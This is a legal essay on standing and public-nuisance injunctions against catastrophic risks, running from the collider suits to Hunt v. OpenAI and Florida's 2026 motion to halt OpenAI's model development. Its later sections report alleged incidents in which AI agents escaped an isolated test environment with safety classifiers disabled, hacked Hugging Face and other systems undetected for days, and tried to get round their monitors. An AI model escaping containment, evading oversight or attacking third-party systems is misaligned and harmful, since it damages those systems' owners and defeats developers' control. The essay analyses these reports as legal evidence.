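Illinois regulations required the most hazardous landfills to be "secure without engineering", which meant that the ground had to contain the waste without drains or pumps. A frontier model capable of causing a catastrophe has no such natural barrier, so its safety depends on training, access controls and monitoring, all of which are engineered and can fail. A judge who took the same approach to AI would ask what the model could do if every safeguard failed, and the developer of a very capable model might not have a reassuring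 answer.

The court accepted that the public needed chemical landfills but stressed that this one was in the wrong place, quoting an earlier judge's description of a nuisance as "a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard". Its order closed the site but left SCA free to bury waste somewhere safer. Like the gunpowder orders, this order has no close equivalent for an AI model.

Removing the danger might be easier with AI in one respect, because deleting an unreleased model would endanger nobody, whereas digging up leaking drums could have caused the accident the village feared. But deletion would come too late once the weights were public, and it would remove only one model. The developer would still have the staff, chips and methods to train another, so a judge who wanted to remove the danger permanently would also have to restrict future training.

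## Two federal suits dismissed for lack of standing: the Large Hadron Collider (2008–2010) and Hunt v. OpenAI (2025)

The village of Wilsonville had an obvious stake in a landfill that lay mostly inside its boundaries. Someone who fears the end of the world has more trouble establishing standing, the personal stake that federal courts require. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that a plaintiff lacked standing to sue over black holes that a particle collider might create. In 2025 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a suit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, for the same reason. Neither court decided how dangerous the technology was.

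### The federal test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The US Supreme Court infers from these words that a plaintiff must have standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), it listed three requirements:

- an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and either actual or imminent;
- a causal link between that injury and the defendant's conduct;
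- a likelihood that a ruling for the plaintiff would remedy the injury, which lawyers call redressability.

The plaintiffs in *Lujan* were conservationists who objected to American support for projects abroad that threatened endangered species. Two of them had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see the animals. The Court held that an intention to go back "some day" did not make their injury imminent.

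*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made it harder for people who fear future harm to establish standing. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their conversations with people abroad. By five votes to four, the Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs had relied on a chain of guesses: that the government would target their contacts, use this law and not another, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and pick up the plaintiffs' own words.

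The majority admitted in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, the justices described the two phrases as alternatives, and a plaintiff can now rely on either. In 2024 they held that doctors who opposed the abortion pill mifepristone lacked standing, explaining that a moral or policy objection alone is not enough.

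"Certainly impending" resembles the "necessarily result" standard in nuisance law, and "substantial risk" is closer to what Oklahoma requires. But a federal court must find that a plaintiff has standing before it can decide the nuisance claim, so a federal court in Oklahoma could dismiss a suit that would have succeeded under the state's nuisance law.

Some appeals judges have considered how serious the threatened harm is. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit said that a plaintiff can show a smaller increase in probability when the injury is more drastic. In 2006 it let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although the rule gave each person only about a one in 200,000 lifetime chance of a non-fatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two or more of them would probably get the disease. The 2006 reasoning is hard to apply to a catastrophe, because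 if there is a one in 200,000 chance that everybody dies, the most likely number of members harmed is zero, however large the group. Both decisions also came before *Clapper*.

### The suit to stop the collider

The Large Hadron Collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory, built it to collide beams of subatomic particles. In March 2008, before it started up, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii without a lawyer. They feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth by starting a runaway reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet" (a lump of exotic matter), by creating a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet, or by producing a magnetic monopole that set off another runaway reaction. They acknowledged that other theories predicted none of these outcomes.

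Wagner and Sancho relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental impact of "major Federal actions" before taking them. They did not claim that the collider was a nuisance. They named CERN as a defendant, but it denied that they had properly served it with the complaint. That left the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, which had helped to pay for the machine.

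The Department of Energy relied on a review in which CERN's safety group found "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter. The group argued mainly that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider can produce, and have not destroyed them. This argument did not fully cover black holes, because one made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano tried to address this by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars should not have lasted as long as they have.

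The trial judge did not have to evaluate any of this. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that she had no jurisdiction because the collider was not a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9 per cent, and earlier courts had found 10 per cent too little. American officials could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Having ruled on jurisdiction, Gillmor did not consider the government's further argument that the plaintiffs lacked standing. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but that people should pursue it through politics.

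When she ruled on 26 September 2008, the collider had already broken down. A faulty electrical connection had punctured its cooling system, and the escaping helium had torn part of the machine from its anchors in the concrete floor. The repairs delayed the first collisions by more than a year.

Wagner appealed. A group of physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, filed a brief through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) arguing that the claim was speculative and that the plaintiffs had no particularised injury. The collider had been running for months when three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal for lack of standing in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). The judges said an injury in fact requires "some credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences".

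The judges gave better reasons on causation and redress. CERN owned and ran the collider, so an American agency's failure to write an environmental report would not cause the destruction of the Earth, and a victory for Wagner would not have stopped any collisions. On injury, the judges did not say how they had assessed the threat or how probable it would have to be. Their decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

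### The European suits

Opponents of the collider also failed to stop it in Europe. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), the fullest legal study of the dispute. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt and gave no reasons.

In Germany, a woman named Schröter sued to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. She lost in the lower courts and took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, arguing that the state had a duty to protect her life. In February 2010 that court declined to take up her complaint. It held that she had to explain how the experiments could at least conceivably cause the harm she feared, however great that harm, even the destruction of the Earth. The court said that a general distrust of the laws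 of physics was not enough, and that to raise a reasonable doubt she had to address the arguments against it.

The German judges came closer than the Ninth Circuit to saying what would have been enough. A plaintiff worried about AI could probably meet their threshold, because developers themselves describe in some detail how they might lose control of a model.

### Whether a court can forbid carelessness

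No judge had ruled on the merits of the collider dispute, so Johnson wrote it up as a problem for a court to solve. An injunction would have been easy to justify if CERN had threatened to destroy the Earth on purpose, but CERN intended only to switch on the collider. Johnson therefore asked whether a court can enjoin negligence, stopping an activity just because it is unreasonably unsafe, when no statute prohibits it.

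American courts rarely enjoin negligence before it injures someone, and Johnson gives two explanations. First, negligence is not a complete legal wrong until somebody gets hurt. A person can drive carelessly all day without violating anyone's rights, so a judge asked to act in advance has to predict the injury as well as evaluate the conduct. Second, people seldom need such an injunction. If a drunken neighbour fires a gun in his front garden, the parents next door call the police, and if a whole industry is unsafe, people campaign for regulation.

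Johnson still found some examples. A New Jersey court held in 1976 that it could protect a telephone company employee from her colleagues' tobacco smoke. A federal judge in New York wrote in 1982 that courts may enjoin life-threatening activities before anyone is hurt. The psychiatric patients in that case objected to a homeless shelter next to their hospital, but they had not proved that it endangered them.

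The closest example is *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1946). A coal company in Kentucky was removing the pillars that held up its mine, and the railway above feared landslides. Equal numbers of experts testified on each side. The trial judge refused an injunction. He thought some slipping was probable, but that a landslide would kill people only through "a coincidence of events" that hardly amounted to a probability. He also thought stopping the work would cost the coal company far more than it would benefit the railway. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed because lives were at stake.

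That case helps someone who fears a small chance of a deadly accident, but the railway owned the tracks above the mine, so it had the personal stake that Wagner lacked. It was also suing the company doing the digging.

When the science is too hard for a judge to follow, Johnson suggests examining the people who say the activity is safe. The judge can ask whether their theory might be defective, whether they might have done the work badly, whether they were too trusting or failed to look, and whether they had an interest in the answer. CERN boasted that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, so few experts on the collider were independent of it. A judge in an AI case would face a similar difficulty, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

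The collider's record since then is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems. Johnson notes that a stable black hole might gain mass slowly at first, so a few uneventful weeks would not have shown that the machine was safe.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gave critics of the collider a more precise argument. When scientists calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening, that is the chance if their reasoning is sound. The chance that their reasoning contains a mistake is usually much larger than one in a billion.

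Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then contributes one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the scientists made a mistake.

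A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who know that an error can kill, get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time. NASA lost a spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Scientists can also calculate correctly and still be wrong, because their model is bad or rests on a theory that does not apply.

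Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster at the collider, but that at a conference Mangano gave a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than one in a billion. Nobody can be nearly that sure that an argument is correct, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the actual risk.

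A second, independent argument reduces this risk. In the example above, if two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. CERN's defenders argued both that tiny black holes would evaporate at once, as theory predicts, and that they would be harmless even if they did not, as the old stars suggest. But arguments about the same physics are rarely fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller.

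This reasoning is sound, but it would not have won Wagner's case. Its result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues concede is especially hard to estimate. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence that the machine is dangerous. The plaintiff also has the burden of proof, and a one in a million risk is far from "certainly impending".

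The correction would have less effect on a dispute over AI, because it matters only when the calculated risk is tiny. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent would hardly have to change its estimate. The same doubt applies to a plaintiff who claims to have shown that catastrophe is almost certain, because the plaintiff's argument may also contain a mistake.

### A Hawaii resident sues OpenAI

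Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and campaigner for AI safety, had spent two years trying to get Hawaii's legislature to regulate AI. On 6 May 2025, representing himself, he sued OpenAI in the federal court that had heard the collider case. He asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show it had adequate safety measures.

In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt called this a pause, not a permanent ban. He wanted OpenAI to restore its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety research, follow its own published plan for highly capable AI, reform its governance, and protect elections and Hawaii's culture. He argued that the company itself had endorsed these measures.

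Hunt made five claims under state law:

- public nuisance;
- breach of the public trust, a doctrine in Hawaii's constitution that requires the state to protect natural resources;
- defective design;
- failure to warn;
- negligent design.

He described warnings by AI researchers and industry leaders about human extinction, but most of the specific injuries he alleged were less severe. He said AI might eliminate professional jobs, disrupt tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and language, spread misinformation and worsen inequality.

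OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), it argued that public nuisance does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from using a lawful product, and that Hunt was raising policy questions that no court could resolve. The nuisance argument is too broad if it means that potential harm never counts, since courts have enjoined gunpowder stores and a pesticide-filled landfill because of the harm they might cause. OpenAI's objection that the harm was abstract is stronger. According to MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), Hunt replied that Hawaii's public trust cases already provided a framework for preventing irreversible technological harm.

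Judge Jill Otake dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025. When she quoted Hunt's allegations, she italicized "could", "may" and "potential", as in the claims that jobs "could" disappear and that AI "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She held that these harms were too speculative to be certainly impending and too general to be concrete.

Hunt also had not shown that the harms he alleged would affect him personally. He said his expertise in AI safety and years of advocacy gave him the kind of stake that Hawaii's state courts accepted. Otake answered that anyone suing in federal court must meet the stricter federal test, under which expertise does not count. She quoted a California judge who had told other plaintiffs that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting" when they sued OpenAI over AI's risks to humanity.

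She also found that the order would not remedy the harm, because other companies with similar AI systems could still operate in Hawaii. A more basic problem, which she did not mention, was that keeping people in Hawaii from using ChatGPT would not protect them if OpenAI lost control of a dangerous model in California. In Wagner's case, by contrast, stopping the collider would have removed the danger he feared, since no other machine could match its energy, but he had no way to stop it from Hawaii.

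Otake did not decide whether deploying AI without adequate safeguards is a public nuisance. She gave Hunt until 8 October to amend that claim and the three claims about design and warnings. She dismissed the public trust claim for good because the doctrine imposes duties on the state, and OpenAI is a private company.

After the September ruling, Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an order against OpenAI, and on 9 October the judge told the company to respond (Mealey's, 2025, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*). OpenAI responded within a week, again arguing that possible future harms to Hawaii are not an injury and that excluding one company would not prevent them (Mealey's, 2025, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*).

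### A harm that everyone shares

Otake faulted Hunt for not showing that AI would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii. Taken literally, this requirement would allow residents to sue a company that threatened their street, but nobody could sue a company that threatened the whole planet.

The Supreme Court, however, distinguishes a complaint about government or corporate misconduct, which everyone can make equally, from a physical injury that many people suffer at once. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a case about false information online, the Court observed that the victims of a mass accident share their injuries widely, yet each has suffered a particular harm. If a black hole had swallowed the Earth, Wagner's death would have been a particular harm to him even though everyone else died too. The Ninth Circuit rejected his fear as speculative, not as too widely shared. Otake seems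 to have come close to adding public nuisance's special-injury rule, which requires harm different in kind from the public's, to a federal standing test that has no such requirement.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best authority for a plaintiff who fears a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Massachusetts and others sued because the EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastal land, even though climate change harms people everywhere. It called the risk of catastrophic harm "remote" but "nevertheless real". It also held that a remedy does not have to solve the whole problem. Cutting emissions from American cars would reduce the risk to some extent, even though they were only a fraction of the world's total.

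Hunt cited the case to show that an order against one large AI company would be worthwhile. Otake replied that Congress had given people a right to challenge the EPA's decisions, and that plaintiffs with such a right do not have to meet all the usual standards of immediacy and redress. Hunt had no comparable statute, and he could not claim the "special solicitude" that the Court had said Massachusetts was entitled to as a state. A plaintiff also cannot count on the present justices to extend that idea, since three of them suggested in 2023 that lower courts should not use it.

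Private plaintiffs have kept losing climate cases since then. Twenty-two young people challenged three of the president's executive orders on energy. The trial judge found that they lacked standing and that the court could not remedy their injuries, and dismissed the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in June 2026, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026).

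Someone whom an AI system had already harmed would be a better plaintiff for a federal AI case, but past harm may not be enough for an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police officers had choked during a traffic stop could sue for damages but could not get an order against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Similarly, a company that had suffered one attack by an AI agent would need evidence that it was likely to suffer another to get an injunction.

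### State courts and attorneys general

Article III binds only federal courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state courts may hear cases that a federal court would have to turn away, and each state has its own rules on who may sue. Hunt chose to sue in federal court, and wrote in Scientific American that it was a suitable place to deal with questions of interstate commerce.

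It was probably a mistake, because Hawaii's Supreme Court had relaxed the special-injury rule in *Akau v. Olohana Corp.* (1982), a dispute over paths to public beaches. A member of the public in Hawaii can sue to protect public rights if the injury is real and the defendant will not face many separate suits. Hunt would still have had to show a real injury, but not one that set him apart from other residents.

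OpenAI could have tried to move such a case to federal court, as defendants from other states often can. But if a federal judge finds that the plaintiff in a case moved from state court lacks standing, federal law requires the judge to send the case back rather than dismiss it. A company that moves a case and then contests standing may therefore end up back in state court.

State attorneys general can bring these suits more easily than private plaintiffs, because their job is to prevent harm to everyone in the state. States have also long been able to sue in federal court, as Missouri did over Chicago's sewage. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), Georgia won its case against two smelters whose fumes were destroying its forests. Justice Holmes wrote that a state has an interest in "all the earth and air within its domain", and the Supreme Court relied on his opinion in *Massachusetts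 v. EPA*.

A state that sues in its own courts does not have to overcome these precedents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on a statute that lets public officials end a public nuisance. Four nonprofits also sued five AI companies in a California state court, through Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

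The standing requirement can also protect a state's suit from federal interference. In 2025 the US government sued Hawaii over the state's plan to make fossil fuel companies pay for climate damage. Hawaii brought its own case in state court. In April 2026 Gillmor, the judge in the collider case, dismissed the government's suit because the United States lacked standing (*USA vs. State of Hawaii Climate Change Lawsuit Order to Dismiss*, 2026).

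## Florida's motion to stop OpenAI developing new models (2026)

Hunt lost in federal court because he had no personal stake in the dispute. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, avoided that problem by suing OpenAI in a state court on the public's behalf. On 28 September 2026 he asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop the company developing new AI models without independent safeguards. He relied on public nuisance law, and he had evidence that Hunt lacked, because OpenAI's agents had recently broken into other organisations' computers.

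### A complaint about harm already done

Uthmeier had sued five OpenAI entities and their chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June in Highlands County, Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, made children dependent on it and weakened its users' ability to think. Several of the ten counts rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's consumer protection statute. Others allege negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud, and the last alleges a public nuisance.

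Nearly all of this concerns people who had used ChatGPT, or the victims of people who had. The same is true of the nuisance count, where the harms are self-harm, violence, eating disorders, addiction and cognitive decline. Human extinction comes up only a few times. Uthmeier quoted a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine might wipe people out while pursuing some unrelated goal. In the defective design count, he alleged that the defendants released ChatGPT although, by their own account, it could cause "the extinction of humanity". His next paragraph began "More immediately" and went back to self-harm and violence. He cited the risk of extinction to show that the defendants were reckless, but did not ask the court to prevent it.

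Uthmeier's allegations about safety work matter more to a judge deciding about future models. He alleged that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to keep advanced AI from turning against people, but gave the team only 1 to 2 per cent. He also alleged that the company evaluated GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in one week when proper testing would have taken months, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. The owners in the Louisville powder house case won in large part because the powder house was carefully managed, so proof of carelessness could count heavily against OpenAI. But Uthmeier took much of this from press reports, and he would need witnesses or documents to prove it.

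He asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders against deceptive practices and against collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. He did not ask the court to stop OpenAI developing anything.

### To federal court and back

OpenAI removed the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce. A state is not a citizen of any state, so OpenAI could not base federal jurisdiction on the two sides coming from different states and needed a question of federal law. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), OpenAI pointed to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal statute that Florida had cited to show that OpenAI's data collection was unfair under state law.

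On 10 July Florida asked Cannon to return the case to state court and make OpenAI pay the costs of its removal to federal court. Florida argued that it had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026) reports that Florida called the company's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused it of trying to delay the litigation.

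The federal court sent Florida's case back to state court in September. It held that state consumer protection claims did not give it jurisdiction merely because they rested on a breach of federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). It also rejected "complete preemption", the argument that federal law occupies the field so fully that a state claim is really a federal one. The ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law overrides some of Florida's claims. It may also argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT tells people. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University is contesting that defence in a separate suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

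Once the case returned to state court, Florida did not have to argue about Article III standing. The delay also helped Florida, because the most useful evidence for a ban on new models emerged over the summer.

### What Florida asked for in September

Most of Florida's motion concerns ChatGPT as a consumer product. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida wants the court to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI misrepresenting how safe and accurate the chatbot is. Florida also objects that ChatGPT uses first-person language and tends to prolong conversations.

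Florida's remaining request is to bar OpenAI, and Altman personally, from developing AI models without guardrails from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The consumer protection claims fit the orders about children and advertising, but they do not obviously cover a model that nobody has sold yet. To support the request about development, Florida cites its public nuisance laws. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026), which reproduces a report from the technology site Ars Technica, quotes Florida calling OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man".

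A judge could grant the orders about children and refuse the order about development. One reason to refuse is that Florida is asking for more before trial than it asked for in the complaint. A temporary injunction is meant to protect what the plaintiff might eventually win. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court threw out an interim order that stopped companies moving their property out of the country, because no final judgment in the case could have dealt with that property. Uthmeier has a partial answer, because he asked in the nuisance count for an injunction to "halt the threat of future harm". He could also amend the complaint to say plainly that this includes new models.

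### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

Florida's courts grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff shows:

- a substantial likelihood of winning the case;
- that money would not be an adequate remedy;
- that irreparable harm is likely without the order;
- that the order would serve the public interest.

This test is close to the federal one in *Winter*, but it omits the balance of hardships. A judge can still consider what OpenAI and its users would lose under the order when weighing the public interest. A ban on new models would leave the millions of Floridians who use ChatGPT with the existing models, so they would lose less than if the court took ChatGPT away.

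A state has two advantages over a private plaintiff. When a government sues to enforce its police power, meaning its general authority to protect health and safety, Florida appeals courts presume irreparable harm (*Ware v. Polk County*, 2005). The judge may also excuse the state from posting a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. No private plaintiff could cover those losses for OpenAI, which investors value at over $850 billion, according to the complaint.

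The presumption does not help Florida show that it is likely to win, and the state's nuisance statutes are an awkward basis for the ban. Section 60.05 of the Florida Statutes lets the attorney general sue to enjoin a nuisance when one "exists", and refers to another section for the definition. That section deals mainly with premises, such as a "building, booth, tent, or place" that tends to annoy the community or injure its health. OpenAI develops its models outside Florida, and a model it has not trained does not yet exist. Section 823.01, which makes nuisances a crime, is broader. It covers all nuisances that "tend to" annoy the community or injure the health of citizens in general, and "tend to" is at least forward-looking. Uthmeier also pleaded common-law nuisance, which does not depend on either statute and can cover threatened harm.

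OpenAI's best Florida precedent is probably *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001). Miami-Dade County had sued gun makers and asked the court to declare their business methods a public nuisance and order them to redesign their guns. A state appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit, calling it an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary". Decisions of one Florida appeals court bind trial judges throughout the state unless their own appeals court has ruled differently, so a judge in Highlands County would have to follow this one or distinguish it. Florida could distinguish it on the facts. The gun makers had sold their products to other people, who then misused them, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into other computers. That distinction works well for the allegations about the agents, but less well for the complaint's original allegations about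 what customers did after talking to ChatGPT.

The consumer protection statute may give Florida a better way to prevent future harm. It authorises an injunction against anyone who has violated it, is violating it or is "otherwise likely to violate" it. It also prohibits unfair practices. Under the test that Uthmeier quoted in the complaint, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Florida's courts give weight to how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and federal judges interpret similar words in federal law, which cover practices "likely to cause" such an injury. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a laboratory that had exposed patients' records online, the FTC held that a practice can be unfair under those words if the possible injury is large, even if it is improbable. The federal appeals court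 that covers Florida suspended the FTC's order, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. In 2018 it overturned the order for a different reason, that its terms were too vague to enforce. So Florida would struggle to win on a small chance of catastrophe under this statute too.

### What the agent incidents prove

Florida relied mainly on incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got past their restraints and tampered with other people's systems, "sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge" (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

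The most serious incident was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In a letter that several states sent OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had switched off the "production classifiers", filters that normally stop a model from pursuing dangerous hacking, and had failed to check that the environment was isolated. The agent exploited a software vulnerability to reach the internet. The letter cites a Reuters report that the agent then spent days hacking Hugging Face and that, according to sources, OpenAI did not notice for a week. Later in August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI and announced that the model had got into several computer networks.

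This breach is much better evidence of threatened harm than any that Hunt offered. An agent escaped its developer's containment and acted against a third party for days. It happened during development, before any release, so it also supports Florida's decision to seek an order covering development as well as sales. OpenAI can reply that it deliberately removed the filters for the test. That makes the breach weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which runs with the filters on, but makes little difference to the danger of testing, since a developer that wants to know what its next model can do will probably remove them again.

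Each of the other incidents adds less on its own. Florida cites an attack on RubyGems, a service from which programmers download shared Ruby code. Many programs depend on code from such services, so someone who corrupted that code could harm people far from the original target. The attack shows that agents can select such a target, but not that they can spread damage through it.

An agent also got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access to a statistics website is much less dangerous than access to a hospital's equipment, and the Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor. It is more worrying that the breach happened in June and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). Judges who tell a plaintiff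 to come back when the danger is closer, as Pearson told Fletcher, assume that the plaintiff will learn of the danger in time.

Florida also cites attempts to hack US government websites. The attempts show what the agents will try to do. If the sites' defences held, that is also some evidence that important targets can withstand such attacks.

Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, say that Florida also cited an Axios report from two days earlier. According to Axios, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including agents escaping from their test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get round the systems that monitored them. The incidents varied in severity, and investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of those they had examined.

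Each side can use that record, but it cannot settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been 30,000 comparable incidents and no catastrophe. Under a standard statistical rule, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit here is one in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 30,000 incidents would be 95 per cent. The actual chance per incident could also be zero.

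Florida has to show how these break-ins could lead to a disaster. It argued in the motion that it was "only by the grace of the Almighty" that an OpenAI agent had not yet shut down a power grid or "compromised" a water supply, which might mean contaminating the water or only breaking into the supplier's computers. This is an argument from near misses, like the one about the Missouri powder factory's earlier explosions. Florida would need the same kind of expert to explain how an agent that can break into a website could also take over the controls of a waterworks, and why it would try.

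Florida could more easily prove that there will be another break-in. Several agents had already got out or attacked other systems within a few months, so a judge could find a further intrusion highly probable, the standard in *Wilsonville*, without accepting any claim about extinction. The plaintiff in *Lyons*, the chokehold case, lacked such evidence of repetition. But to justify stopping all new models until a third party approves the guardrails, Florida would have to show that no narrower order, such as one to contain the agents better, would work.

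Florida's case also relies on two sets of harms that are hard to combine in one argument. The injuries in the complaint happened in Florida but came from models already on sale, so a ban on developing new models would not stop them. The break-ins are a reason to restrict development, but Florida has to show a threat to the public in Florida, and the known targets were a technology company, a programming service, a foreign government and federal agencies. A threat to the state's power grid or water supply would qualify, which may be why Uthmeier chose those examples.

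### Asking to be tied to the mast

Florida argued that OpenAI's own leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Slashdot describes three pieces of evidence for this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, had written of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". An OpenAI essay, *An Alien Mind*, and an open letter signed by 1,300 employees in the AI industry had both called for enforced slowdowns in frontier AI development if they became necessary.

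Florida can use these statements as evidence that the danger is real. OpenAI cannot easily call a risk imaginary when its own board member takes it seriously, and a judge choosing between rival experts may give special weight to people who speak against their employer's commercial interest. The statements also weaken any argument by OpenAI that a slowdown could never serve the public.

They prove less about probability, because a "meaningful risk" might be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Christiano was also writing about AI progress in general, not about a particular model that OpenAI was about to train. People who want a power to slow development if necessary have not conceded that slowing it is necessary now.

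OpenAI did not agree to the order Florida requested. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Axios that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position is reasonable, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still object to stopping alone while its rivals take its customers. Uthmeier replied in a video that Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. If Altman joined, the parties could agree on terms and ask the judge to make them binding, and Florida would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely.

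If public warnings like these become the main evidence for shutting down a company's research, its lawyers will tell it to stop giving them. Regulators and the public would then know less about a danger that the developers understand best.

### OpenAI's pause and the rule on voluntary cessation

Shortly before Florida filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models. According to Walker and Lotz, it would resume only when it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements" in place. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.) The pause therefore covered much of what Florida wanted to stop, but OpenAI would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough, while Florida wanted a third party to approve them.

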